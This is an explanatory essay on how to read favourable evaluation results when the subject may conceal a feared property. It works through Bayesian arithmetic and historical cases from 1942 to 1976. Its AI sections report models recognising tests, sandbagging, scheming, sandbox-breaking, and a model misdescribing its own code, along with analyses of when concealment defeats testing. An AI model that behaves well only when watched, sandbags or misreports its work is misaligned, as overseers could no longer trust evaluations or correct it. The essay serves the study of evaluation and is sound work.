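# Interpreting favourable evaluation results when the evaluator expects concealment

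## What changes when an evaluator expects concealment?

An evaluation tests whether a subject has a property that the evaluator fears. The subject may be a person, an organisation, a state or an AI system. For example, arms inspectors look for forbidden weapons, security services look for spies, and AI companies look for models that deceive their users. A favourable result, also called a pass or a clean result, means that the evaluation found no sign of the feared property. This is ordinarily good news, but it is harder to interpret when the subject may know about the evaluation and have a reason to defeat it. A concealer is a subject that has the feared property and tries to hide it, aiming for the same result that a sound subject gets without trying.

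The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the technical report Anthropic released with that AI model in autumn 2025, illustrates the difficulty. It includes findings from Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deception and was given an early version before the release. Apollo saw strategic deception in 0% of cases, against up to 12% for the comparison models. In its written reasoning, the model also identified the scenarios as tests of honesty, often explicitly and correctly. It made unambiguous remarks of this kind at a rate of 58%, against 22% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some cases the model behaved more honestly in the runs where its reasoning showed high awareness of the test, and Apollo wrote that it could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the low deception rate.

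Anthropic's own tests gave the same result. The model took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 runs of staged scenarios, such as one where it could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. In another test, of whether it would flatter a user's political views, the model replied, "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, 2025). The evaluators called that test "somewhat clumsy".

### Three readings of a pass

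Such a result can still be reassuring. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) conceded that awareness could explain much of the improvement but doubted that it was the main cause. The model also improved on parts of the evaluation that gave it too little context to tell a test from an ordinary request. Outside the tests, Anthropic ran an automated monitor over roughly 10% of the model's actions while staff used the model for everyday programming, and found no more worrying behaviour than in earlier models. This is decent evidence, though a monitor can miss such behaviour, and everyday programming seldom includes the incentives to misbehave found in the staged scenarios.

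Others conclude that the pass carries no information. Anthropic took this view of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a system card passage that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. The company withheld the full results of its blackmail tests and related tests because the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests. All the scenarios were variants of three basic stories, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise the others even when it did not say so. On this reading, the pass gives the evaluator no reason to trust the model more or to suspect it more.

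The harshest reading treats the pass as a bad sign in itself. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. Both new versions also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Within two days, peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* on running Fable 5.2 on a set of programming tasks that invite cheating. The cheating rate was close to zero on almost every task, and the model seemed "almost unbelievably honest". In the few runs that the automated grader had flagged, the model had described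 its solutions as using numbers that differed from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered, although the flags had at first looked like the grader's mistakes.

The work was quick, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also supports the harsh reading less than it appears to, because the evidence against Fable 5.2 came from its code. The low cheating rate only prompted someone to look there. A pass would count against a subject on its own only if concealers passed more often than sound subjects do.

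### The arithmetic of a pass

Suppose that 50 of 100 subjects are sound and the other 50 have the feared property. An evaluator who knows only this and draws one subject at random should give it a 50% probability of being sound. This starting probability is called the prior. The evaluator then runs a test that flags 45 of the 50 unsound subjects (a detection rate of 90%) and wrongly flags 2 of the 50 sound ones (a false alarm rate of 4%).

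The subjects that pass are 48 sound ones and the 5 unsound ones that the test missed, so the probability that a subject that passes is sound is 48 in 53, or about 91%. This updated probability is called the posterior. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass supports the conclusion that a subject is sound. It is the probability of a pass if the subject is sound (96%) divided by the probability of a pass if it is not (10%), or 9.6.

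Now suppose the 50 unsound subjects learn to hide their unsoundness, so the test catches only 2 of them. The sound subjects and the test procedure stay the same.

| | Before the 50 learn to hide | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound subjects that pass | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Unsound subjects that pass | 5 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 9.6 | 1 |
| Chance that a subject that passes is sound | 48 in 53 (91%) | 48 in 96 (50%) |
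| Chance that a flagged subject is unsound | 45 in 47 (96%) | 2 in 4 (50%) |

With a likelihood ratio of 1, a pass now leaves the evaluator's prior unchanged. A failure does too, because the test flags sound and unsound subjects at the same rate.

Small changes in the false alarm rate now determine which of the three readings is correct. If the test flagged no sound subjects, 50 sound and 48 unsound subjects would pass. A pass would still count very slightly in the subject's favour, since 51% of passing subjects would be sound. If the test flagged 5 sound subjects, 45 sound and 48 unsound ones would pass. The share would drop to 48%, and a pass would count very slightly against the subject. In practice an evaluator seldom knows whether the subject has learned to hide, so a realistic estimate has to combine the two columns of the table.

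The likelihood ratio applies to any prior. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. An evaluator who believes that only 20 subjects in 100 are sound starts from odds of 1 to 4. A pass on the original test moves those odds to 2.4 to 1, or about 71%, so even a fairly suspicious evaluator ends up thinking the subject is probably sound. After the 50 have learned to hide, the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged, so a trusting evaluator and a suspicious one still disagree as much as they did before the test.

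More testing of the same kind does not fix this. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this point in *The Evaluation Differential*. If one model behaves honestly in every test-like setting and never in ordinary use, and another behaves honestly half the time in both, a score that weights the two settings equally comes to one half for each model, however many runs it includes. An evaluator can tell the models apart only by measuring each setting separately. Measuring only in test-like settings is worse still, because the first model gets a perfect score there.

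They also work through how such a gap affects a safety limit. Suppose a model schemes (covertly works against its developers' wishes) in 5% of test runs, and the limit for safe use is 10%. If, for illustration, the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use. Without an estimate of the suppression, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model is within the limit.

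### What a subject may hide

How strongly a pass counts as evidence also depends on what the subject would be hiding. When that is a capability, such as the skill to break into computer networks, the favourable result is a poor performance, which the subject can easily fake. Success at the task is much firmer evidence, because a single success shows that the subject has the capability.

An intention is harder to establish. AI researchers usually speak of a propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the choice. A favourable result shows good behaviour on the occasions that the evaluator sees, but the model may misbehave later, so no single performance can rule that out. Failures are ambiguous too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is in a test, but may also behave badly because it has detected that it is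 in a simulation, where nothing has consequences.

A subject can lie about a past act or destroy the traces, but it cannot undo the act, and the evaluator can look for evidence that does not depend on how the subject behaves today. Fable 5.2's false descriptions of its own solutions came to light because the code was still there to compare them with.

In AI research, evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness does not imply concealment, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

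A model that does not mention a test may still have recognised it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on the test, without prompting, in 16.6% of its outputs, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Yet when the institute asked the models outright to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. The institute's later *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore measures a model's ability to tell the difference separately from its unprompted remarks. It adds that if the task itself makes the model suspicious, and the same tasks occur in real use, the model will be just as suspicious there, so the test remains a fair sample of its behaviour.

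Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It hides a capability, and the low score that results usually looks the same as honest inability.

Apollo also found some of this in Sonnet 4.5, which underperformed when hints in its instructions suggested that a high score would lead to unlearning, a kind of training that removes a skill. A misaligned model could also gain a better chance of deployment and lighter monitoring from a low score, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report as described by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A skill can also be hidden without any scheming by the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) lists as possible causes failed attempts to train a dangerous skill away, which can leave it hidden but intact, and people deliberately training a model to defeat the evaluation.

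Clinical psychologists have long faced concealment by patients who feign an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes one of their methods, which uses multiple-choice questions. A patient who cannot answer the questions will score at chance, while one who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. The method does not catch a patient who deliberately scores at chance.

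### The two errors

An evaluator who cannot rely on a pass can go wrong by trusting a subject that is hiding something or by rejecting one that is sound. The harm from misplaced trust is more obvious. AI companies use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which precautions a model needs, so a model that sandbags may reach the public with too few precautions, and no one will know about the risk. Regulators and buyers who rely on the same result will make the same mistake.

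Refusing a sound subject is an error, though it can easily look like mere caution. Suppose the evaluator of the 100 subjects thinks that trusting a concealer is nine times as bad as refusing a sound subject. The evaluator should then accept a subject only if it is more than 90% likely to be sound. With the original test, a subject that passes is just over 90% likely to be sound, so the evaluator accepts 48 sound subjects and 5 concealers. Once the 50 unsound subjects have learned to hide, every subject is 50% likely to be sound whatever its result, so the evaluator refuses all 100, including the 50 sound ones. An evaluator who minds wrongful refusals more than misplaced trust would accept everyone instead, including all 50 unsound subjects. When the test is worthless, the outcome depends entirely on the prior and on which error the evaluator fears more.

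An evaluator who expects concealment can also be wrong about the direction of the error. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about whether they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, though one would expect models to behave better when they think they are in a test. The models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still informative. An evaluator who had marked all of these models down for their awareness would have made them look worse than they were.

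A subject with nothing to hide may have no better evidence to offer than another favourable result. A model that lacks a dangerous skill will score low, and so will one that is hiding it. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) treats telling the two apart as essential to trustworthy evaluation, and looks for statistical tests that could do it from a model's scores alone. Without some such method, the honest model cannot clear itself by trying harder, since it has no hidden skill to reveal. When the subject is a person or a state, the evaluator's disbelief also weakens the incentive to cooperate, because if openness and obstruction lead to the same verdict, openness is a burden that brings no benefit.

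## When does a pass tell nothing, and can it count against the subject?

Probability theory does not allow every possible result to count against the subject, though an evaluator who has stopped trusting passes may start to treat them that way. In the earlier example of 100 subjects, a pass on the original test has a probability of 53% and would raise the probability that the subject is sound to about 91%. A fail has a probability of 47% and would lower it to about 4%. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, equals the prior of 50%.

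This holds for any test, because every sound subject must either pass or fail:

P(sound) = P(pass) × P(sound | pass) + P(fail) × P(sound | fail)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the prior and the right side is the average posterior. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. An evaluator who expects to be more suspicious after the test, whatever the result, should already be that suspicious.

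If a pass raises suspicion, a fail must lower it, and the rarer result must have the larger effect. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that a subject will pass, and says that a pass would lower the probability of soundness by 1 percentage point. A fail would then have to raise that probability by 19 points, which few people who call a pass suspicious would accept.

### The witch trials

*A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, a translated extract from a 1631 book by the German Jesuit Friedrich von Spee, describes trials that broke this rule at every step. If the accused woman, whom Spee calls Gaia, has led an evil life, the judges count it as evidence of witchcraft. They count a good life as equally strong evidence, since witches "usually try to appear to be especially virtuous". They take fear in prison as a sign of a guilty conscience and calm as typical of witches. If she refutes the charges,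 they treat her eloquence as new evidence. If a woman hears that others have denounced her and runs away, they consider her guilty, and if she stays, they say the devil is holding her there.

Suppose a judge thinks Gaia is 20% likely to be a witch and 70% likely to have led a good life. If learning of a good life raises the probability of guilt to 25%, learning of an evil life must lower it to about 8%. The judge may treat either a good life or an evil life as evidence of guilt, but not both. The mistake is hard to notice in a single trial, because each trial uses only one of these inferences. Spee had heard the confessions of many condemned women, so he could compare cases.

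A more careful judge could have argued that witches go to extremes, so unusual wickedness and unusual piety are both evidence of guilt. That argument is consistent as long as an ordinary life counts in the woman's favour, but Gaia's judges did not treat an ordinary life as a possibility.

### Crude violators and concealers

The value of a pass depends on how the evaluator divides the unsound subjects between concealers and crude violators, who have the feared property but do little to hide it. Conservation of expected evidence does not determine that value, and a low prior does not by itself make a pass worthless.

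Suppose the evaluator thinks the subject is 50% likely to be sound, 30% likely to be a crude violator and 20% likely to be a concealer. Sound subjects pass 98% of the time, crude violators 10% and concealers 95%. Of 100 subjects, 49 sound ones, 3 crude violators and 19 concealers would pass, or 71 in all. Dividing each number by 71 gives the probabilities after a pass.

| | Sound | Crude violator | Concealer |
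|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of passing | 98% | 10% | 95% |
| After one pass | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| After a second identical pass | 72% | 0.5% | 27% |
| After a fail on the first test | 3.4% | 93% | 3.4% |

One pass raises the probability of concealment from 20% to 27%, but it lowers the probability that the subject is unsound in any way from 50% to 31%. An evaluator who thinks only about concealers will wrongly feel that the pass has made things worse. The pass nearly eliminates the crude violators, and their share of the probability goes to the other two types almost in proportion. The odds of a sound subject against a concealer therefore hardly change, from 2.5 to 1 before the test to about 2.6 to 1 after it.

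This is also why repeating the test soon adds little. Once the crude violators have been ruled out, each further pass multiplies the odds that the subject is sound by only 98/95, or about 1.03. The evaluator would need 66 passes in a row to be 95% sure. This assumes that a concealer has an independent 5% chance of being caught each time. A concealer that has recognised a test once will probably recognise it again, in which case repeats are worth even less.

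The likelihood ratio of the first pass is about 2.2, because 98% of sound subjects pass and 44% (22 of 50) of unsound ones do. If all the unsound subjects were crude violators, the ratio would be 9.8. If they were all concealers, it would be 1.03, and a pass would raise the probability of soundness from 50% to only 51%.

Two evaluators see the same pass. The first gives the subject only a 10% chance of being sound but thinks any violator would be crude, so the pass raises the estimate to 52%. The second starts at 50% but thinks any violator would be a concealer, so the pass raises the estimate only to 51%. They now roughly agree about the subject, although the pass was strong evidence for the first and almost none for the second.

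Some arguments that tests cannot establish soundness omit this step. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests may be unable to single out one hypothesis about a model's values if the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is under evaluation. The argument reasonably assumes that the range of hypotheses includes some that agree on every tested case and differ elsewhere, so no number of passes can prove soundness. But a pass can still be strong evidence if such hypotheses are improbable. If only 2 of the 50 unsound subjects were perfect concealers and the other 48 were crude violators, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be about 7.

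### When a pass is bad news

A pass lowers the probability that a subject is sound exactly when unsound subjects, taken together, pass more often than sound ones. Crude violators seldom pass, so this can happen only if concealers pass more often than sound subjects. If the evaluator has already ruled out crude violators, a higher pass rate among concealers is enough to make a pass count against the subject.

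Concealers might pass more often than sound subjects, who have no reason to rehearse and make honest mistakes. Suppose sound subjects pass 90% of the time and concealers 99%. If every unsound subject is a concealer, a pass lowers the probability of soundness from 50% to 48%. With the original mix of 30 crude violators and 20 concealers, the same pass raises it to 66%. In that mix, a pass would lower the probability only if sound subjects passed less than about 46% of the time. If sound subjects always pass, a pass cannot count against a subject, because concealers cannot pass more often.

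The condition is therefore hard to meet on a first test. An evaluator who says a pass is a bad sign should be able to explain why sound subjects would fail more often than concealers.

Suspicious people sometimes argue instead that an enemy planning one large act of sabotage would forbid small ones, so a quiet period is what such a plot would produce. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, made this kind of argument about Japanese Americans in 1942. The numbers in the table can represent this case too. The sound subject is a population with no saboteurs, where 2% of the time an accident looks like sabotage. The crude violators are amateurs who act at once, and the concealer is an organised network that is waiting.

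The defence is right that quiet makes an organised network more probable, raising it from 20% to 27%, but only because quiet makes amateur saboteurs much less likely. The probability that there are no saboteurs at all also rises, from 50% to 69%, and their absence explains the quiet slightly better than a network does. Anyone who uses the defence must also accept that a small act of sabotage would have been evidence against a network, cutting its probability to 3.4%. An official who would have taken a burnt warehouse as proof of the network cannot also take the absence of sabotage as proof of it.

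A better version of the defence concerns harm. If the network would do more than about four times as much damage as the amateurs, the expected damage rises after a quiet period, even though saboteurs of any kind have become less likely. At ten times the damage, it rises by nearly a fifth. That could justify guarding power stations and bridges. But most of this expected damage comes from the 20% probability that the evaluator gave the network at the start, which cannot have been based on the quiet.

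### Results that are too good to be true

A single pass can raise the probability that a subject is sound even when a long run of passes lowers it. Take again the sound subjects who pass 90% of the time and the concealers who pass 99% of the time, with the original mix of types. The probability of soundness is 66% after one pass and 67% after two, then falls to 65% after three, 49% after ten and 27% after twenty. The early passes rule out the crude violators. After that, each pass is mainly evidence of concealment, because sound subjects fail through honest mistakes more often than concealers fail.

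*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a closely related effect, in which the hidden fault lies in the test. One example is a Roman pot found in Britain, which may have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test detects a trace element found in British clay, but gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, wherever they were made, the maker added the element during production, and the test is then positive 90% of the time. The probability of a British origin rises with the first few positive results, peaks at five in a row, and then falls back towards 50%, because so many positives without an error suggest a contaminated pot.

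Their main example is the police identity parade, where a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line of people. In the experiments they drew on, witnesses failed 48% of the time to identify a culprit who was present. They estimated that a witness would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time, and supposed that 1% of parades are biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, it peaks below 95% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52% with thirteen. This is because thirteen witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect in only about one in 5,000 fair parades, but in about a quarter of biased ones. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

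Spee had made a similar point about witnesses who agree. His opponents argued that when many accused witches named the same woman, they must be telling the truth. He replied that the names often had a common source, because court officials let slip who had been denounced, rumours spread, and some interrogators asked about particular people by name during torture. Gunn and colleagues cite an older example from the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where defendants went free if all the judges found them guilty of a capital crime. They find that this rule has a sound statistical basis when there are 23 judges and a small chance of biased proceedings, though they add that real judges' verdicts are not independent because judges talk to each other.

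In these examples the fault is as likely to affect an innocent suspect as a guilty one, so a long run of agreement returns the probability to its starting point. If the fault were more common on one side, for example if 80% of the contaminated pots were British, the probability of a British origin would settle at 80%. Concealment is an extreme case because only unsound subjects conceal. That is why the run of twenty passes left the probability of soundness well below its initial 50%.

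Even when a run of passes never counts against the subject, the chance that the test is broken limits what repetition can achieve. Gunn and colleagues show this with a test for prime numbers, which many encryption systems need. Each round wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so in theory 64 rounds reduce the risk to at most 1 in 2^128. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number, and further rounds don't reduce that risk. They put the chance of such an error at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is more than 2^80 times the theoretical risk.

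Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same problem. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The evidence comes from tests in which a procedure called an "oracle" judges whether each output is correct. In one example, an expert's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a reported failure.

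This happens because the expert starts to doubt the oracle. On the expert's assumptions, a typical system that met the target would have failed about seven times in that many tests. A perfect record is therefore surprising unless the oracle is defective, since a defective oracle in this model never reports a failure. The expert's probability that the oracle is defective rises from 0.6% to about 47%. The expert also believes that a defective oracle tends to go with a faulty specification, and a faulty specification with a less reliable system, so the expert comes to doubt the system too.

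Littlewood and Wright found such cases by numerical search, and they do not claim that real experts hold beliefs like these. They also show that the effect disappears if the claim is that the system is perfect. A perfect system passes every test, so a clean record can never count against that claim. As before, a pass can count against the subject only if sound subjects sometimes fail.

Salako and Zhao (2022) later reached a similar result by a different method in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They consider an assessor who doubts that each run of a program is independent of the one before, and calculate the lowest confidence in the program's reliability that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In some scenarios, this minimum is lower after no failures than after a few. Continued success also eventually lowers it if the assessor was not confident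 enough to begin with.

A spotless record is suspicious only if the evaluator can estimate how often a sound subject would fail and has reason to think that a concealer or a broken test would produce fewer failures. A concealer that knows this reasoning can also fail occasionally on purpose.

### When anyone can pass cheaply

So far the pass rates have been fixed, but a concealer chooses how to behave, and its choice depends on what it gains by passing. Game theorists study such choices with signalling games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the standard version before modifying it. In the standard version, a sender knows its own type and chooses a message, and a receiver sees the message but not the type, then acts. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the receiver's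 beliefs are consistent with how the sender behaves.

Suppose that any subject gains 10 units from being trusted, and that a concealer loses 1 unit by passing while a sound subject loses nothing. If the evaluator trusts those who pass, every subject gains by passing, so they all do. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same message and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Because a pass was certain, it leaves the prior unchanged, by conservation of expected evidence. If a concealer lost 12 units by passing, faking a pass would not be worthwhile, which is the idea behind costly signals.

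Pooling also requires the evaluator to be willing to trust subjects on the prior alone. Suppose half the subjects are sound, and the evaluator will trust a subject only if it is at least 90% confident that the subject is sound. If all the unsound subjects faked a pass, the evaluator would trust no one and faking would gain them nothing. In equilibrium, only about one unsound subject in nine fakes a pass, and the evaluator accepts one passing subject in ten. A pass now carries information, but the evaluator still refuses nine out of ten sound subjects.

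*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to an AI coding assistant. A company runs 1,000 tests on the assistant and will then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write code with security holes. If a misaligned assistant wrote such code at random in 1% of all tasks, passing every test would cut the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use, it behaves well in every test and misbehaves afterwards, so the 1,000 passes don't show whether the assistant is misaligned.

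Even an assistant that cannot recognise tests can limit what the company learns by misbehaving rarely. In the simplest version of the model, the assistant gains nothing from behaving well in real use, and its best policy when facing 1,000 tests is to write bad code in about 1 task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%. With 10,000 tests, it would misbehave about a tenth as often and still have a 37% chance of passing them all. The extra tests would still help the company by reducing the expected number of security holes from an assistant that passes, from about ten to about one.

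In the case in between, whether more testing helps depends on which setting is easier to recognise. Kovařík and colleagues suppose that the assistant occasionally sees something that could appear only in a test, or only in real use. If real use is often recognisable, the assistant can behave well until it sees a sign of real use. It then passes every test, and adding more tests makes no difference. If tests are often recognisable instead, a task with no sign of testing is probably real. The assistant may then misbehave whenever it sees no such sign, and a test without one will catch it.

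In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model an AI system that can hide a capability but not fake one. The evaluator tests the system and then limits what it may do. Each system also has a bias, the gap between what it wants and what the evaluator wants.

If more capable systems are more biased, the evaluator wants to restrict them more tightly, but they can score low on purpose to get the looser limits meant for weaker systems. The evaluator's best policy is then to set the same limit for every system, so the evaluation adds nothing. If more capable systems are less biased, the evaluator can give the loosest limits to the systems with the highest scores, because the weaker, more biased systems cannot produce those scores. The evaluator then does as well as if it knew every system's capability and bias.

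## How was good news read as deception from 1942 to 1976?

Intelligence officers and statesmen rarely know the pass rates needed for such calculations. They have reports they cannot fully check and a view of the adversary they already held. In five cases between 1942 and 1976, people in authority took a reassuring report as a sign of deception. Surviving documents from most of these cases show how they reasoned and whether they were right.

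### The missing saboteurs

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed an order that let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they designated. Two days later Earl Warren testified before a congressional committee in San Francisco. Nobody had found any sabotage by Japanese Americans in California, and many people concluded that none was planned. Warren called the quiet "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" in an extract from his evidence, *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (1942). It convinced him, more than perhaps any other factor, that sabotage was coming and had been timed, just as the attack on Pearl Harbor had been.

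Warren assumed that sabotage was coming and used its absence so far to infer its timing. That absence could not show that a network existed, so he needed separate evidence of one. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren* (1942), he offered county officials' maps of the land that Japanese residents owned or occupied. In the coastal counties south of Point Reyes, he found Japanese residents near virtually every airfield, railway, highway, power line and reservoir. That list is so long that most farms in a settled county would be close to something on it.

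Warren had a better argument from Santa Barbara County, where Japanese farmers lived all around the installations in the Santa Maria Valley but not in the Santa Ynez Valley, which was just as fertile and had no installations. A congressman asked whether shrewd buyers might have chosen land near aircraft factories because they expected its value to rise. Warren said he had no knowledge of that and was inclined to doubt it. The maps did not show that any of these farmers had done or planned anything wrong.

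Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, had made the same argument a week earlier when he recommended the removal. He wrote that the absence of sabotage so far was a "disturbing and confirming indication" that it would happen. Yet DeWitt also believed almost every report of enemy activity. On 3 February he told the Secretary of War that spies on the coast were in regular radio contact with Japanese submarines. According to the history that the National Park Service reproduces, the federal agency that monitored broadcasts knew of no more than 10 to 25 probable cases of illegal transmission on the whole coast. Its staff found that the army and navy were reporting each other's signals as Japanese. DeWitt therefore counted both activity and inactivity as proof of the threat, which conservation of expected evidence rules out.

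Curtis Munson, a Chicago businessman who gathered intelligence for Roosevelt, pointed out that saboteurs had given Japan no help at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, although Hawaii had a large ethnic Japanese population. This was much better evidence against a waiting network than the quiet in California, because such a network should have acted that day. Warren cited Pearl Harbor as a reason for suspicion, at a time when false stories of sabotage in Hawaii were circulating.

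Munson's reports appear in *Personal Justice Denied*, a federal commission's review of the removal four decades later. Munson expected some sabotage, mostly by agents sent from Japan, and thought only 50 or 60 people in each naval district were really dangerous. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, estimated that there were about 3,500 possible saboteurs and spies in the whole country, and said the authorities could identify them individually. Both men saw some risk, but neither recommended removing everyone.

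The army nevertheless forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. Congress stated in 1948 that there was no record of any sabotage or espionage by them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people in guarded camps had little opportunity for either. Hawaii is a fairer comparison, because most of its ethnic Japanese residents stayed in their homes. One of the few foreign residents tried there for war-related crimes was a German paid by Japan.

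The Justice Department also disputed DeWitt's official account of the removal. Ennis, a lawyer there, wrote that it contained "numerous false statements", including the claim about radio contact with submarines. *Memo regarding DeWitt's Final Report* (1944) called for a public correction because lawyers were already citing the account in Korematsu, the Supreme Court case on whether the removal was legal.

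### Moscow and the Cambridge spies

During the same war, the Moscow headquarters of the Soviet secret service, later called the KGB, suspected that five of its agents in the British government were really working for the British. The service had recruited all five after their time at Cambridge University. One of them, Kim Philby, rose to head the section of British intelligence that worked against Soviet spies. Another, John Cairncross, passed on details of the German Tiger tank's armour in time for Soviet engineers to design a shell that could pierce it.

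A New York Review of Books article reviewing three books about the spies describes Moscow's reasoning. Moscow could not believe that British intelligence would give sensitive work to men with known communist pasts, or that Philby could have moved so easily from one secret service to another. When Philby took over the anti-Soviet section, Moscow asked him for a list of all British spies in Russia. He answered that there were none, and his Soviet superiors took this as proof that he was a double agent.

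The story comes from retired KGB officers and from Philby's KGB file, which a Soviet writer had obtained. The reviewer mocks the trade in such material, so the details deserve some caution. The story supports the claim that reports of little British spying made Moscow more suspicious, but it describes only one exchange with one agent.

If the story is accurate, Moscow's inference was less foolish than it looks. Suppose headquarters was 95% sure that Britain had spies in Russia. It would then expect an honest Philby, who would know the truth, to report that there were none only 5% of the time. If a double agent would give that answer half the time, he would be ten times as likely to give it as an honest agent. If headquarters had been only 50% sure about the British spies, it could have learned nothing about Philby from the same answer.

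The conclusion depended on a belief about Britain that nobody in Moscow was testing and on a guess about what a double agent would say. British controllers who wanted Moscow to trust Philby would probably have given him a few expendable names, since a blank list would have looked odd. If a double agent would answer "none" only 5% of the time, the answer should not have counted against Philby, even if Moscow was already 95% certain he was a double agent.

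Good information also failed to settle whether the spies were genuine. Britain and the Soviet Union were allies against Germany, so Britain lost little if Moscow received true information about German tanks. British secrets were a better test, and the spies supplied suitcases full of them. Yet in 1944 an officer named Elena Modrzhinskaya compiled a dossier meant to prove that all five were double agents. Investigators made Philby write out his life story repeatedly so they could look for discrepancies, while he was working all hours to send Moscow documents. Headquarters eventually cleared the five, and their later careers left no doubt that they had been genuine Soviet agents.

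The reviewer traces the suspicion to Stalin, who thought that every failure was someone's fault and ordered the service to find traitors in its own ranks. An officer who vouched for a foreign agent took a personal risk. Two of Philby's handlers had already been shot in the purges of the 1930s, so their successors had a strong reason to prefer suspicion whatever the evidence.

### Dulles and Soviet conciliation

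After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet government made several conciliatory moves. In 1955 it signed a treaty ending the occupation of Austria, and in 1956 it announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959, was not reassured. In response to the troop cut, he said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

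The political scientist Ole Holsti examined this attitude in *The Belief System and National Images* (1962). He collected 434 of Dulles's public statements, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress, and extracted 3,584 assertions that judged the Soviet Union. He scored them on four scales: how hostile Soviet policy was, how strong the country was, how successful its policies were, and how good or bad it was overall. He could then see which judgements changed together over the years.

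Dulles saw more Soviet hostility at some times than at others, but his overall opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed with it. When he saw less hostility, he also saw a weaker and more frustrated adversary. Holsti called this an "inherent bad faith" model of the enemy. Someone who holds it takes hostile acts as evidence of the enemy's true character and friendly acts as evidence that the enemy is too weak to be hostile.

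Weak states do sometimes make concessions, so Dulles may have been right about particular moves. But a government acting in good faith would have been at least as likely to make the same moves, and none of them improved his opinion. Interpreting concessions as signs of weakness also encourages more pressure, and a government that meets more pressure after each concession has little reason to make another.

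Holsti's figures describe what Dulles said in public, when he had to hold allies together and persuade Congress. Historians who later worked from his private papers, including Richard Immerman, found him more flexible. Later events did not settle what the Soviets intended. Soviet troops left Austria in 1955 and stayed out, but they crushed the uprising in Hungary in 1956.

### Nosenko and the "Monster Plot"

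Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, first gave information to the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. He returned in January 1964 and asked to defect. Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union, had killed President Kennedy two months earlier. Nosenko said he had personally handled the KGB's file on Oswald, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald and had nothing to do with the assassination.

Nosenko had brought another piece of good news in 1962, and it mattered more inside the CIA. In 1959 the Soviet authorities had arrested Pyotr Popov, a military intelligence officer spying for the Americans. The agency feared that someone in its own ranks had betrayed him. Nosenko said that a maid had put a chemical powder on the clothes of an American embassy officer, which allowed the Soviet postal service to detect the letters he mailed for the CIA. If this was true, Popov's arrest was not evidence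 of a traitor.

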